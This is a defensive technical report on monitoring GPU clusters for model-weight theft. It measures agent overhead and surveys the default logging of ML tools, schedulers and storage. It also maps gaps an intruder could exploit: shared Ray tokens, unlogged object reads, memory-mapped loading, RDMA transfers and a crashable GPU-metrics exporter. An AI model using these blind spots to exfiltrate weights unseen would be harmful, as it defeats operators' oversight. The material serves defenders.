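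These changes raised the full machine's average processing rate by a factor of 1.75, and by 2.2 in its fastest cycles, compared with a baseline that Petrini and colleagues extrapolated from half the machine. The result shows that background software can halve the speed of a tightly coupled program. It does not show how much of the slowdown came from monitoring, because the team made several changes together and none of the daemons it names was a security agent.

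Petrini and colleagues also built a simulator to estimate how much each source of noise contributed. With 1 ms of computation between exchanges, removing the noise on the three special nodes in each group improved the simulated exchange by 35 percent, but removing the brief kernel interruptions on every node helped far more. Measurements after the clean-up showed that longer interruptions mattered more when there was more computation between exchanges. When processors exchanged data without pause, 66 percent of the remaining loss came from kernel activity lasting under 3 ms. With 5 ms of computation between exchanges, 52 percent came from interruptions longer than 18 ms.

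GPU training steps are much longer, lasting from a tenth of a second to several seconds. An 18 ms interruption is 18 times as long as a 1 ms computation but less than 2 percent of a one-second step. The microseconds that an agent adds to each event probably matter little to such a job. The agent's rare, long activities, such as a disk scan, a software update or a large upload of stored events, are more likely to be a problem.

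Practitioners recognised early that the lesson has limits. In a message to the Beowulf mailing list, a forum on building clusters, Pittman (2007) quotes another member, Mark Hahn, who loved the ASCI Q paper but stressed that it concerned very large programs with frequent global exchanges. Hahn thought a cluster of 2,000 nodes that ran only jobs of 1 to 100 cores could ignore the problem. The same applies to a GPU cluster that runs hundreds of small experiments.

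### Stragglers in current GPU clusters

GPU clusters already lose a lot of time to stragglers. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) used simulation to estimate how fast a cluster's training jobs would have run without them. Stragglers caused problems in 42.5 percent of the traced jobs and wasted 10.4 percent of all allocated GPU-hours. In jobs that ran more than three times slower than they should have, fewer than 3 percent of the workers caused the slowdown. The slow operations were mostly computation rather than communication, which led to the hypothesis that faulty or misconfigured servers were usually the cause.

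*Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025), by contrast, found no stragglers in GPU computation across 350 jobs, but found them in data pre-processing in 18 percent of jobs and in communication in 83 percent. It links them to processor and bandwidth use, and a monitoring agent adds to both. The two studies traced different jobs and may have distinguished computation from communication differently.

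Neither set of figures separates the effect of monitoring from other causes. They still matter for interpreting a small overhead figure, because delays on different nodes do not simply add up. If a step already waits 100 ms for a faulty server, a 50 ms pause on a healthy node does not lengthen it. An agent's effect would therefore be largest on a well-maintained cluster, where little else delays the steps, and hardest to detect on a badly maintained one.

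Zheng and colleagues list logging overhead among the types of production problem that their tool helped Alibaba's engineers diagnose, along with overheated GPUs and contention in the kernel's file system code. The logging may have been the applications' own rather than a security tool's.

### The cost of recording kernel events

Researchers have directly measured the cost of kernel auditing and eBPF collection, though on machines without GPUs. In *eAudit* (2024), Sekar, Kimm and Aich configured several collectors to record about 80 system calls for every process, including each read and write. Their main file benchmark, Postmark, imitates a mail server that handles many small files. Another benchmark repeatedly starts a trivial program. The table gives each collector's processor time as a percentage of the benchmark's own.

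| Collector | Many small files | Repeated program starts |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit (eBPF, research system) | 4% | 5% |
| sysdig (kernel module) | 65% | 57% |
| CamFlow (modified kernel, research system) | 50% | 39% |
| Linux audit system | 900% | 118% |
| Tracee (eBPF) | 270% | 184% |
| Tetragon (eBPF) | 694% | 615% |

The overhead figures for some systems are too low because the collectors lost events and so did less work. With up to 12 processor cores busy, sysdig lost over 95 percent of events in the worst case. In an earlier test on a smaller machine, the Linux audit system lost no events, but it slowed the program-start benchmark about fivefold and the file benchmark about eightfold. An operator who read only the overhead column could easily prefer a collector whose overhead was low because it dropped most events.

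These conditions are also harsh. Sekar and colleagues doubt that the audit system or Tetragon was designed for continuous logging of system calls. During a Linux kernel compilation, which computes heavily and makes relatively few system calls, sysdig kept nearly every event. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) found the same pattern with an earlier research system, whose collection overhead was negligible for a kernel compilation and reached 15 percent on Postmark. The overhead depends on the number of events recorded per second, regardless of the processor's other work.

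eAudit lost no events, and its own processor time averaged 3.1 percent of the benchmarks', with a median of 48 nanoseconds per system call. But the benchmarks took 18 percent longer to finish on average, or 5.8 percent longer without the three that Sekar and colleagues included to push the rate of system calls to its limit. An eBPF collector does part of its work inside the monitored program's own system call, so the program waits for it. The processor use that a system monitor displays for the agent doesn't include that part.

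Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, measured much lighter collection. On a 24-core server, they recorded a single type of event per test while a program accepted 50,000 network connections, created 50,000 files of 512 kilobytes, or started 50,000 processes. Recording added about 1 to 2 percent to the processor time of the network and process tests, and about 7 to 13 percent to that of the file test. The increase varied with where in the kernel the eBPF program attached and whether it also recorded if the kernel allowed the operation. Part of the added time in the file test comes from work the kernel does when it creates a file. Stealing a checkpoint involves opening an existing file to read it, which this test did not time separately.

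The same authors tested complete collection systems. eAudit again lost no events, with an overhead of 5.9 percent on the network test and 12 percent on the file test. SPADE, a research system that takes its events from the Linux audit system, lost 91 to 99 percent of them. This seems to contradict Sekar and colleagues' finding that auditing lost nothing, but SPADE builds a graph from the events it receives, and the losses may have occurred at that stage.

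For a cluster operator, the time added per event is probably more useful than a percentage from a benchmark. *Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on auditing in real-time systems, timed a single system call 1,000 times with and without the Linux audit system. Auditing added just under 100 microseconds at most, and 1 microsecond or less when the rules did not cover the call. An operator can multiply the larger figure by the estimated number of recorded events a job produces per second to get a cautious upper estimate of the added time.

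### Which workloads would feel an agent

On each node, a monitoring agent should slow GPU-bound training jobs less than other workloads, because once started they open few files, start few programs and keep their network connections open. If a node recorded 500 events during start-up and each added the full 100 microseconds of delay, the total would be 0.05 seconds in a run that may last weeks. The main risk for these jobs is the amplification of rare pauses, which grows with the number of nodes.

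Loading training data from many small files resembles Postmark, the benchmark on which nearly every collector did badly. Image datasets often contain millions of files. If a node opens 5,000 of them per second and an audit rule covers the dataset, auditing would use half of one core at the worst-case figure from *Ellipsis*. That is under 1 percent of a 64-core server, but that time is added to the processes that feed the GPUs, and those processes may already be the slowest part of the pipeline. Packing the samples into a few large files removes most of the audit events. Language-model training often does this anyway, for reasons unrelated to security.

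The operator can also leave the dataset out of the rules and log access only to the checkpoint directory. This lowers the cost, though perhaps not to the 1 microsecond that *Ellipsis* measured for a system call not listed in any rule, because the kernel still has to check whether each opened file is in the watched directory.

Checkpoints contain a lot of data but few files. Each node typically writes one file or a handful, and recording each file opening takes a fraction of a millisecond. Even recording every write adds little delay if the program writes in large pieces. A terabyte checkpoint spread over 1,000 nodes is a gigabyte per node, or 1,000 writes of a megabyte each, and at 100 microseconds per write the delay would be 0.1 seconds. However, an agent that scans or hashes the contents of each new file has to read the whole gigabyte back, and on a parallel file system a thousand agents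 would do so at the same time. This load, which NIST's draft warns about in its remarks on scanning, is a good reason to exclude checkpoint directories from content scans while still recording who opens the files.

Processor time on the host matters most for latency-sensitive inference. Before the GPUs can answer a request, the host has to schedule the work and convert the request's text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model processes. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that tokenisation could take up to about 80 percent of the time before the first token of an answer, when inputs were long and the system had already processed most of each input in earlier turns. The host also has to start work on the GPUs at least once per generated token. If the host is late starting work on any one GPU, all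 the GPUs that share the model wait, as nodes do in training.

Chung and colleagues served models on four and eight GPUs with different numbers of CPU cores. With only one more core than GPUs, requests sometimes timed out. Among the configurations that could be compared, ample cores cut the time to the first token by a factor of 1.47 to 7.11. The study did not test security software, but a security agent competes for the same cores. On a server already short of cores, even a small demand could lengthen the slowest response times, which service agreements often limit.

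An inference server also handles many short network connections, which agents usually record, but it loads its weights from storage only when it starts. Recording file opens therefore adds almost no overhead after startup. An operator worried about latency could keep recording file opens, which matter most for weight theft, and record less detail about incoming connections, which the public interface in front of the server probably logs anyway.

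### Spare processor time and limited collection

Defenders of monitoring can argue that a GPU node's host processors have time to spare, because most of the computing happens on the GPUs. The test servers that Chung and colleagues used had 64 cores for eight GPUs. In the older ASCI Q study, SAGE ran well when it left one of the four processors in each node idle, because the idle processor absorbed the background work. Before any daemon had been removed, running three processes per node on the full machine gave 1.87 times the processing rate of running four. Reserving one core in 64 for monitoring would take up a much smaller share of a node's processors than reserving one in four.

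However, the spare processor time may not be on the cores a job is using. Chung and colleagues analysed 4.65 million allocation records from a cluster and concluded that jobs commonly receive too few processor cores for their GPUs. A scheduler can give a job four GPUs and eight cores, leaving it short of cores while others in the same machine sit idle. A monitoring agent that shared the job's eight cores might slow it down, but one confined to the idle cores would not.

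An administrator can confine the part of an agent that reads events to chosen cores, but the agent's eBPF programs run on whichever core makes the system call. Zheng and colleagues describe a related case at Alibaba, in which one process entered each collective operation 0.6 ms late because of network interrupts on the core that its communication thread used. Spare cores elsewhere made no difference. The node appeared healthy, with all the GPUs showing 100 percent utilisation, and an engineer spent two days on a false lead.

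Limiting what the agent collects reduces both components. *Waiting at the front door* (2026), a study of delays in the kernel's network code, found that eBPF programs used more than 25 percent of processor time when attached to every function that handles a packet, but little when attached to a few functions. Sekar and colleagues note that reads, writes, opens and closes make up the overwhelming majority of system calls. Leaving out reads and writes therefore removes much of the load while still recording that a file was opened, which is all an audit file watch records.

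A monitoring agent can also be limited to some of a machine's containers. Linux groups a container's processes so that the kernel can manage them together, and recent kernels can attach an eBPF program to one such group. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and kept events from only one. The overhead of recording process starts was 0.45 percent when the kernel triggered the program only for that container, and 1.66 percent when the program recorded everything and discarded the unwanted half later. An operator could use the first method to monitor researchers' containers and leave out trusted system services, but would then have no record of an intruder who took control of one of those services.

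Some companies run limited collection continuously. Slack's *syscall auditing at scale* describes how the company collects system calls from its machines as a permanent source of security data. Its example rule records each read of one named file, and a rule for a checkpoint directory has the same form. Slack's experience comes from ordinary servers, so it is better evidence that the method is practical than of what it would do to performance on a GPU node.

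Log volume also matters once events leave the node. In tests by Sekar and colleagues, three minutes of Postmark produced 26 gigabytes of Linux audit logs. Even at a tenth of its measured rate, the most compact system in that comparison would produce over 400 gigabytes per machine per day. Performance tracing has the same problem. *Flare* (2025), a diagnostic system for large training jobs, traces only selected operations because a full profile of a 512-GPU job took up 5.5 gigabytes per training step. Limiting security records to a short list of event types makes cluster-wide collection possible, and without such a list a site may end up paying to store logs it cannot search.

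### Commercial agents and what remains unmeasured

No test of a commercial endpoint agent on GPU training or inference appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from performance tools that use similar methods. Zheng and colleagues report overhead below 0.4 percent for SysOM-AI, which has run continuously for more than a year on over 80,000 GPUs at Alibaba. The tool uses eBPF to sample processor activity and time GPU work and collective operations.

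The SysOM-AI figure is strong evidence that eBPF collection on GPU nodes is practical at scale, though it comes from the developers themselves and SysOM-AI is not a security agent. SysOM-AI counts repeated samples inside the kernel and collects the totals every five seconds, which cuts the data by a factor of 10 to 50. A security agent can do this only to a limited extent, because an investigator needs each individual event, with its user and file name. A security agent may also scan files and block actions, which SysOM-AI does not do.

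*Herschel* (2026) measured a profiler on a live inference system. In its lighter mode, the profiler added less than 1.5 percent to the time per generated token, both at the median and for the slowest 5 percent of cases. It ran in short windows, typically 30 seconds, whereas a security agent has to run continuously. *ProfInfer* (2026) found that its eBPF probes added negligible processor load during language-model inference, but it tested them on small single-board computers.

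*Serverless GPU Architecture for Enterprise HR Analytics* (2025) measured the effect of security controls on GPU inference. A full set of controls for a US government security standard raised the time for a batch of 1,000 records from 11.4 to 17.1 ms, an increase of 50 percent. Encrypted connections between services accounted for most of the increase, and audit logging added relatively little, so a single figure for "security overhead" can mislead when it combines several measures. The logging took place in the application, so the result doesn't show how much an agent in the kernel would slow inference.

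CrowdStrike advertises a "single lightweight sensor", while its competitor SentinelOne accuses CrowdStrike's product of "heavy resource consumption". Both are marketing claims with no workload or measurement behind them. The belief that any agent would noticeably slow a training run is largely habit. The best evidence for it comes from a 2003 machine whose programs exchanged data every few milliseconds, and from benchmarks that log every read and write. Neither resembles a GPU training job monitored for process starts, connections and checkpoint opens.

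As Guo and colleagues note, an operator who measures an agent's effect instead of relying on habit may miss the slowdown in a small test environment. In the illustrative example, an agent that slowed a 1,000-node job by 3.2 percent would slow a job on four test nodes by 0.02 percent, far below the normal variation between runs. An operator comparing total run times with and without the agent would not detect the slowdown and might wrongly conclude that the agent is harmless.

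The method that Petrini and colleagues used on ASCI Q avoids this problem. They ran a fixed piece of work many times and timed each repetition. Four nodes running one-second steps for an hour would have about 14 of the 50 ms delays, enough to estimate how often they occur and how long they last. The operator could then use the slowdown formula to estimate the performance loss on the full cluster. If the delays came from a scheduled scan, the operator could keep the agent and remove most of the loss by running the scan at the same second on every node, or while the job pauses to write a checkpoint.

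## Default logs of machine-learning software, schedulers and storage

On a GPU node without an endpoint agent or audit rules, the remaining records come from notebooks, training frameworks, the job scheduler and the storage services that hold checkpoints. Most of these programs write logs, but usually for debugging. Few record by default who did what to which object and when, as an audit log must.

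The table compares eight components under their default settings. Jupyter runs notebooks, which are web pages where a researcher writes and runs code on a node. Ray spreads Python programs over many machines. MLflow keeps a history of training experiments and the models they produced, and vLLM is an inference server for language models. Lustre is a parallel file system. Object storage is a cloud service that holds files, called objects, in containers called buckets, and programs fetch them with web requests. The rows for Jupyter, Ray, MLflow and vLLM, which are open source, describe the free editions.

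| Component | Audit log? | On by default? | Names an authenticated person? | Records the file or model read? | Where is it, and can the job's user alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupyter | No, but it can emit events | No | No, one shared token | Files opened in its browser interface, if events are on | Wherever the operator sends it; yes, if the copy is local |
| Ray | No, but it can export task events | No | No | No | Node disks and the head node; usually yes |
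| MLflow | No, but it keeps a run history | Yes, the run history | No, the client supplies the name | Models that a run saved, not later downloads | Tracking server; yes, unless logins are on |
| vLLM | No, but it logs web requests | Yes, one line per request | No, only a network address | Model name at start-up | The server's own output; yes, for the account that runs it |
| Slurm accounting | Partly, one record per job | No, it needs a database | Yes, a Linux account | No | Management server; no, apart from labels such as the job name |
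| Kubernetes | Yes | No | Yes, a user or service account | No, though it may name the storage volume | Control server or a remote service; no |
| Cloud object storage | Yes | Not for reads | Usually, an account or role | Yes | The provider's log service; not without rights over logging |
| Lustre | Partly, a change log | No | No, a user ID that the node supplies | Only if the operator adds file opens | Metadata server; no |

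Jupyter's logs can show which files someone opened in its browser interface, and vLLM prints the name of the model it loads. For any other program that reads a checkpoint, only storage logs can show which file it read, and neither kind of storage records reads by default. Scheduler logs record the account but not the file. To connect the engineer's account to a checkpoint, an investigator would need both a scheduler log and a storage log, with clocks that agree.

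### Notebooks, experiment trackers and inference servers

A Jupyter server prints its log to the terminal or to a file. By default, it logs failed requests but not successful ones. Since version 2, the server can also emit an event when somebody opens, saves or deletes a file in the browser interface, but it keeps none of these events until an administrator chooses a destination for them. Engineers usually load a model checkpoint with a line of Python, and the server emits no event for this because the process running the code opens the file itself.

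That process does keep a history of the code its user ran, in a database in her home directory. The database could be the most informative file on the node, because it may contain the exact line that loaded the checkpoint. But her account owns the file, so an intruder with her password could change it.

MLflow stores a run for each experiment, with its settings, results and links to the model files it saved. The program that creates the run supplies the user name, normally the name of the operating-system account, and the free server does not verify it. Logins are optional. The run history can show whose job produced a model and when, but it does not record later downloads of that model.

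Some commercial experiment trackers provide audit logs to paying customers. W&B, a competitor to MLflow, records user activity across an organisation, but on its shared cloud service only Enterprise customers can get the audit log. Customers with a dedicated installation that uses their own storage receive a copy there every ten minutes.

vLLM prints the model's name and settings when it starts and then one line for each web request, with the client's network address, the path requested and the result. Releases since the second half of 2025 leave out further details of each request unless an operator turns them on. None of this is a record of access to the weights, because the server loads them before the first request arrives and reads nothing from the checkpoint afterwards. An operator can require an API key, a secret string that clients send with each request, but the default is to accept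 requests without one. In a commercial service, a separate gateway usually identifies customers and keeps its own log.

vLLM also sends usage statistics to its developers by default, including the type of GPU and the architecture of the model. This is telemetry in the plainest sense. The developers learn which hardware people use, and the operator's investigators learn nothing about who loaded a model.

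### Task events in Ray

Ray has changed more than the other tools since 2025. It used to keep its task records for its own dashboard and status queries. From version 2.49, each node can send them as events to an outside address, according to Ray's event export documentation. An administrator has to switch this on for every worker node and supply the address. The feature is in alpha, and its developers warn that the settings and event format may change.

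If a training program runs on Ray, the exported events include the name of each Python function, the job number, the node and worker process that ran it, and the time of each state change. The event for the main program has a field for the command that started it. The published examples contain no field for a user or for the files a task read. An investigator could learn that load_model ran on a certain node at 03:10, but programmers choose function names, so an intruder could give the same name to a function that copies data.

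Records that stay inside Ray are short-lived. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, says the dashboard runs on the cluster's head node and disappears when that node shuts down. Anyscale has an interest in pointing out this gap because it sells a hosted version that keeps task events after the job ends. Google Cloud's *Debug completed Ray jobs with Ray History Server* describes an open-source server and collector that now let users of the free edition examine finished jobs on Kubernetes. These tools are meant for debugging, and the task events they keep still do not include user or file names.

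Anyscale's paid platform has a separate log of what users do. *Audit Logs* describes exporting records of "select user actions" to a storage bucket, each with a time and a user identifier. As of 2025, this log was off by default, and customers had to ask their account team for it. The word "select" does not make clear whether the actions include access to model files.

### Job records in Slurm

Slurm can record every job in a database, but a new installation does not do so until an administrator sets one up. Administrators of shared clusters commonly do, because they need the records to divide computing time between projects. Each record contains the user's Linux account, the project, the nodes, the start and end times and the exit status. Slurm verifies the account when the user submits a job. Ordinary users cannot write to the management server that holds the database, although they choose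 the job's name and can add comments.

The engineer's restart and the intruder's copying job would leave records with the same fields, though the values might differ. The copying job could run for ten minutes on one node and request no GPUs, while the restart occupies 500 nodes for weeks. An investigator who knew the date of the theft could find the short job quickly. But engineers also run short jobs on one node to convert checkpoints, prepare data or test a fix, and the records do not distinguish these from the theft.

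With optional settings, Slurm can store each job's batch script, the file of commands that a user submits. The stored text would include the copying command if the intruder put it in the script, but if the script only started another program, the record would contain that program's name and none of its code. Slurm can also store the total amount of data a job read from disk across all files. A terabyte read by a ten-minute job would be suspicious, but a job that reads a large training dataset could produce the same number.

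Interactive jobs leave even less of a record. If a researcher reserves a node for three hours and types commands on it, the accounting database may hold only a single entry for the command shell, whatever she ran inside it.

### Requests to the Kubernetes control service

Kubernetes has an audit log, but it covers only requests to the API server, the control service that people and programs use to manage the cluster. Such a request might start a pod, which is a group of containers that run together on one node. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes records that can show who sent each request, when, from where and about which object. The API server writes no audit records unless an administrator supplies a policy file listing the events to record and configures a destination for them. The defaults of a managed Kubernetes service depend on its provider.

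The Kubernetes audit policy sets one of four logging levels for each type of request. The server can ignore the request; record only metadata, such as the user, time and object; record metadata and the request's content; or record the response's content as well. The first rule that matches a request decides its level. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, the server does not record a request that matches no rule, so a policy needs a final rule that covers all remaining requests.

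If the intruder in the checkpoint example starts a pod that mounts the checkpoint storage and runs a copying program, a metadata record shows that the engineer's account created a pod with a certain name. A record that includes the request's content also shows the container image, any command line in the request and the storage volumes that the pod mounted. Such a record is the closest Kubernetes comes to recording access to weights. The sample policy in the documentation logs pod changes at the fullest level, but the minimal policy on the same page records only metadata.

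GoLinuxCloud's tutorial *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* explains that audit events cover requests to the API server, not processes inside containers, and advises administrators to monitor the nodes as well. A process in a running pod opens files on a mounted volume through the node's kernel, without contacting the API server. An engineer who mounts a volume of 40 checkpoints and loads one therefore leaves the same audit record as an intruder who mounts the volume and copies all 40. When somebody opens a shell in a running pod, the API server can record the request and the command that started the shell, but not what the person types afterwards.

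Kubernetes can also lose audit events. When it sends them to a remote service, it normally holds up to 10,000 in a buffer and drops new ones when the buffer is full. It counts events lost in export, so administrators can notice some losses. In the strictest mode, the API server rejects a request if it cannot record the request's arrival. If the API server runs in a container, administrators have to store its log on the host's disk for the records to persist.

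The performance argument for leaving endpoint agents off GPU nodes hardly applies to API server auditing. Auditing uses extra memory on the API server, which runs in the management zone, and a training job sends that server few requests after starting.

### Reads of stored objects at the large cloud providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all record who fetches an object from their cloud storage, but none of them does so by default. A company that stores its checkpoints in a cloud bucket and never changes the logging settings therefore has no provider record of who downloaded them.

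AWS keeps audit records in a service called CloudTrail. AWS's *Logging data events* classifies a request to fetch an object as a data event, meaning an operation on the contents of a resource. CloudTrail logs data events only if a customer selects them, and AWS charges extra for them. By default, CloudTrail keeps a recent history of management events, such as creating a bucket or changing its access rules. An investigator might therefore find that somebody opened a bucket to an outside account, but have no record of whether anyone then fetched a checkpoint from it.

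Customers can limit the extra charge by choosing which events to log. AWS's *WKLD.07*, guidance on buckets with sensitive data, explains how to turn off logging for all buckets and then select individual buckets and the type of access. Training on 10 million separate image files could generate 10 million records per pass through the dataset, while fetching a one-terabyte checkpoint in 100-megabyte parts generates about 10,000. Logging reads of the checkpoint bucket alone would cost a small fraction of logging reads of both the dataset and checkpoint buckets, and would capture the records an investigator would need after a theft of weights.

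The selection also needs to cover other places where checkpoints can end up, such as snapshots, which are saved copies of a rented machine's disk. AWS lists requests that read a snapshot's contents directly as a separate type of data event, so a customer who selects only storage buckets will have no record of those reads.

Google Cloud logs administrative changes to storage, and customers cannot turn this off. Reads of objects go in Data Access logs. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* states that these are off by default for every service except some parts of BigQuery, its data analysis product. Once a customer turns them on, they cover reading, listing and copying objects, and the record of a copy between buckets can include the destination. The destination could help distinguish the engineer's restart from a theft, since her training program would have no reason to copy a checkpoint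 to an unfamiliar bucket.

Even when enabled, Google Cloud's audit logs do not track access to public storage objects, according to *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. If a logged-in user downloads an object through a web browser outside Google's console, the record leaves out the user's email address and network address. A customer can also exclude Data Access records from storage to save money. The standard role for viewing logs does not let a person see Data Access records in their default location, so an investigator with only that role could find none and wrongly conclude that logging was off.

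Microsoft's Azure storage service generates a log of operations but discards it until the customer creates a diagnostic setting that specifies where to send it, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*. Each setting applies to one resource, and the customer must select reads, writes and deletions separately. In a case on Microsoft's support site, a customer's log recorded reads and writes but not deletions, so administrators should test each category by performing the operation and looking for its record.

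Tenable's *3.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service*, a copy of a security benchmark, warns that Azure storage logging is best-effort and can be expensive. Some requests may therefore leave no record. A logged download of a checkpoint almost certainly happened, but the lack of a log entry is somewhat weaker evidence that nobody downloaded it.

Object storage records can also understate how often people use a checkpoint. Many clusters copy checkpoints from a bucket to a parallel file system or a node's local disk so that GPUs don't have to wait for the data. The provider logs the copying, but if a hundred jobs then load the local copy, only the node or the file system can record those loads.

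### File opens on a parallel file system

Lustre can keep a change log on its metadata servers, which manage file names and permissions, but it writes no entries until an administrator registers a reader for the log. The standard set of events includes changes such as creating, renaming and deleting files, but not plain file opens. A site that turned the log on to manage backups or clean up old files would therefore still have no record of a process that only read a checkpoint.

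An administrator can set the metadata server to record file opens as well. Each entry can then show the file, the numeric user ID, the node that sent the request and, if the site configures it, the scheduler's job number. In the stolen-password example, the job number would link the Slurm record to the opening of the checkpoint. The job's user cannot reach the entries, and they survive a reboot of the compute node. The metadata server is therefore one of the best places to record access to weights on a cluster whose nodes run no agent.

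The user ID is less reliable than the rest of the entry because the compute node supplies it, and most parallel file systems also trust the node to enforce access control. If an intruder fully controls the node, the entry may name the wrong user unless the site uses stronger authentication between nodes and storage servers. The node's address is harder to falsify and would still lead an investigator to the right machine.

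Recording opens on the whole file system would produce a very large log on a cluster that trains on small files. The change log cannot select events by directory, as a kernel audit rule can, so a site may have to keep its checkpoints on a separate file system to log their opens without logging all the others. IBM's commercial file system, Storage Scale, has a file audit log that covers opens, but only in its higher editions and only after an administrator enables it.

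### Records that name a credential instead of a person

Even a complete log identifies only the credential that the software checked, such as a password, key or token. An investigator has to find out separately who was using it. A personal account on a personal device leaves few candidates, but machine-learning software often relies on credentials that many people or programs share.

Ray is the clearest case, because until recently it had no credentials. Version 2.52.0 added token authentication, which Anyscale described as the first built-in layer of its kind. The feature was off unless an operator enabled it, although Anyscale wrote that it made "secure-by-default the new norm". VulnCheck, a firm that catalogues software vulnerabilities, classed that default as a high-severity weakness because anyone able to reach the cluster's management interfaces could submit jobs. Intruders have used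 unprotected Ray clusters in this way, and even the most detailed task log on such a cluster would not show which jobs were theirs and which were an engineer's.

As of May 2026, Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed "disabled" as the default mode. Ray 2.59 turns authentication on by default for some clusters that start on a single machine. If an operator starts a head node by hand and no token exists, that version prints a warning and starts without authentication. According to its documentation, Ray 2.61 extends the default to every cluster, and a head node without a token does not start unless the operator opts out. The Ray version a site ran therefore matters when an investigator assesses old records.

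Ray's authentication token is a single secret for the whole cluster, and it does not expire. It blocks outsiders but does little to identify which user sent a request. If 40 researchers have copies, a request with a valid token could have come from any of them or from anyone who obtained the file where Ray stores it. To remove one person's access, the operator has to replace the token for everyone.

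Ray 2.55 added a better option for clusters that run on Kubernetes. Ray's guide to the feature explains that each user can present a personal Kubernetes or cloud credential, and that an administrator can withdraw one person's access, though the change may take up to five minutes. The Kubernetes API server performs the check, so a Kubernetes audit policy could record it. The request to check a user's access to a cluster contains the user's name, so a policy that stores the content of these requests would show who contacted Ray. A related request contains the credential itself, so administrators should record only its metadata to keep working credentials out of the log.

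Shared identities also weaken cloud storage logs. Programs on a rented node often fetch checkpoints under a role that belongs to the machine, so the storage log shows the same role for every job on that node, including an intruder's. The scheduler's records can narrow the possibilities if only one job was running there at the time. Giving each job its own short-lived credential is more reliable but takes more work to set up.

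Google Cloud lets a program attach up to four labels, such as a job number or an internal user ID, to a storage request, and it copies them into the audit record. These labels help an investigator match ordinary jobs to their storage reads. They are weak evidence against an intruder, because the program that sends the request also writes the labels.

Even when each engineer has personal credentials, these logs cannot distinguish her from someone using her stolen password, because Slurm, Kubernetes and the storage provider would record her account in both cases. An investigator would have to compare the records with evidence of where she was and which device she used, which usually comes from the login service or her laptop.

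### GPU health metrics and CVE-2026-47483

Dashboards of GPU activity can make a site appear to monitor its nodes closely. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, a common source of this data, reads measurements from a server's GPUs and publishes them for a monitoring system to collect. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* lists the exporter's data as temperature, utilisation, memory use, power consumption and error events, along with each GPU's model and unique identifier. On Kubernetes, the exporter can also label the data with the name of the pod using the GPU.

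Like other performance metrics, these are health data and contain no file names or authenticated users. An investigator could use a pod label to find an account through the Kubernetes audit log, if that log was on.

In 2026 the security company Lava found that outsiders could cut off even this data. The flaw, CVE-2026-47483, was in a diagnostic function of the exporter that accepted requests without a login. According to Help Net Security, enough simultaneous requests could use up the exporter's memory and crash it, which would stop GPU measurements from that server. The load could also slow training or inference there. NVIDIA rated the severity at 8.2 out of 10 and published a bulletin on 28 July 2026. The official description, reproduced in *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists denial of service and information disclosure as possible results.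 OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) listed no known exploitation on the day of publication.

A crash of the exporter would not erase evidence of who read the weights, because the exporter does not record it. Scheduler records, kernel audit records and storage logs come from other programs. A crash would do more harm at a site that relies on GPU metrics as its main warning of unusual activity on compute nodes. The site would lose that warning while the exporter was down, and staff might treat the gap in the graph as a routine fault, since restarts and network problems also interrupt metrics.

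Sources disagree on whether version 4.8.2 fixes the flaw. Help Net Security recommends 4.8.2 or later, while AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists 4.8.2 as affected. Operators can avoid the uncertainty by installing a release newer than 4.8.2 and checking that the diagnostic function, which is off by default in current versions, is still off.

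## Data transfers that host monitoring does not record

Some transfers of model weights would leave no record on the host even if an operator solved the problems of performance, compatibility and default settings, and ran an endpoint agent with suitable audit rules on every GPU node. Network cards, storage devices and GPUs can move data without the operating system handling each operation, a technique called kernel bypass.

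The evidence for this gap comes mostly from design documents, which show which component carries out each step of a transfer. A step that never reaches the kernel cannot appear in records that the kernel supplies. Researchers have tested a few of the steps directly, but they used performance tools instead of security agents.

### Loading a checkpoint through host memory

The engineer's training job normally loads its checkpoint through host memory. *InstantInfer* (2026), a study of how to start language models faster, describes this as the traditional method, in which the software handles the model's tensors (blocks of numbers) one after another. The kernel opens the file and performs every read, so audit rules can cover both. Those rules do not record the last copy, from host memory to GPU memory, because it is not a file operation.

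Some programs load a checkpoint without any read calls. The safetensors file format, which *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes as one of the most popular for language models, lets a program map a file into its memory. The kernel then fetches each part of the file when the program first uses it. *DeepServe* (2025), a system for running models on demand, uses this method so that each process loads only its share of the model. The program still makes system calls to open and map the file, but a rule that logs reads would record nothing. The open and map calls would be the same whether the process used one layer of the model or all of them.

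Administrators can close two smaller gaps with extra rules. Linux programs can queue file operations through the io_uring interface, which has a separate filter in the audit system. *audit.rules(7)* gives an example rule for file opens made this way. Operators may also keep a copy of the weights in a file system that exists only in host memory, to avoid waiting for the disk. *FlashBoot* (2026), a study of weight loading, timed loaders reading from such a copy. Such a copy lies outside the checkpoint directory, so a rule for that directory does not cover it.

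### Remote direct memory access between nodes

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read and write another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. GPU clusters use it to exchange results during training. According to *Userspace verbs access* in the Linux kernel documentation, a program creates connections and registers memory for transfers by sending commands to the kernel through a device file. The program then normally starts each transfer by writing directly to the network card's registers, without a system call.

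Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe *fabric-lib*, software that the AI company Perplexity uses in production for remote direct memory access (RDMA). The operating system helps set up the transfers but takes no part in carrying them out or checking that they have finished. An agent that hooks system calls can therefore record that a process prepared to use RDMA, but not whether it then sent a kilobyte or a complete model. In a one-sided write, no program on the receiving machine takes any action, because the sender needs only the address of the remote memory and a key for it. On NVIDIA's cards, fabric-lib also exchanges its connection handshakes over RDMA, so an agent that records ordinary network connections may miss those as well.

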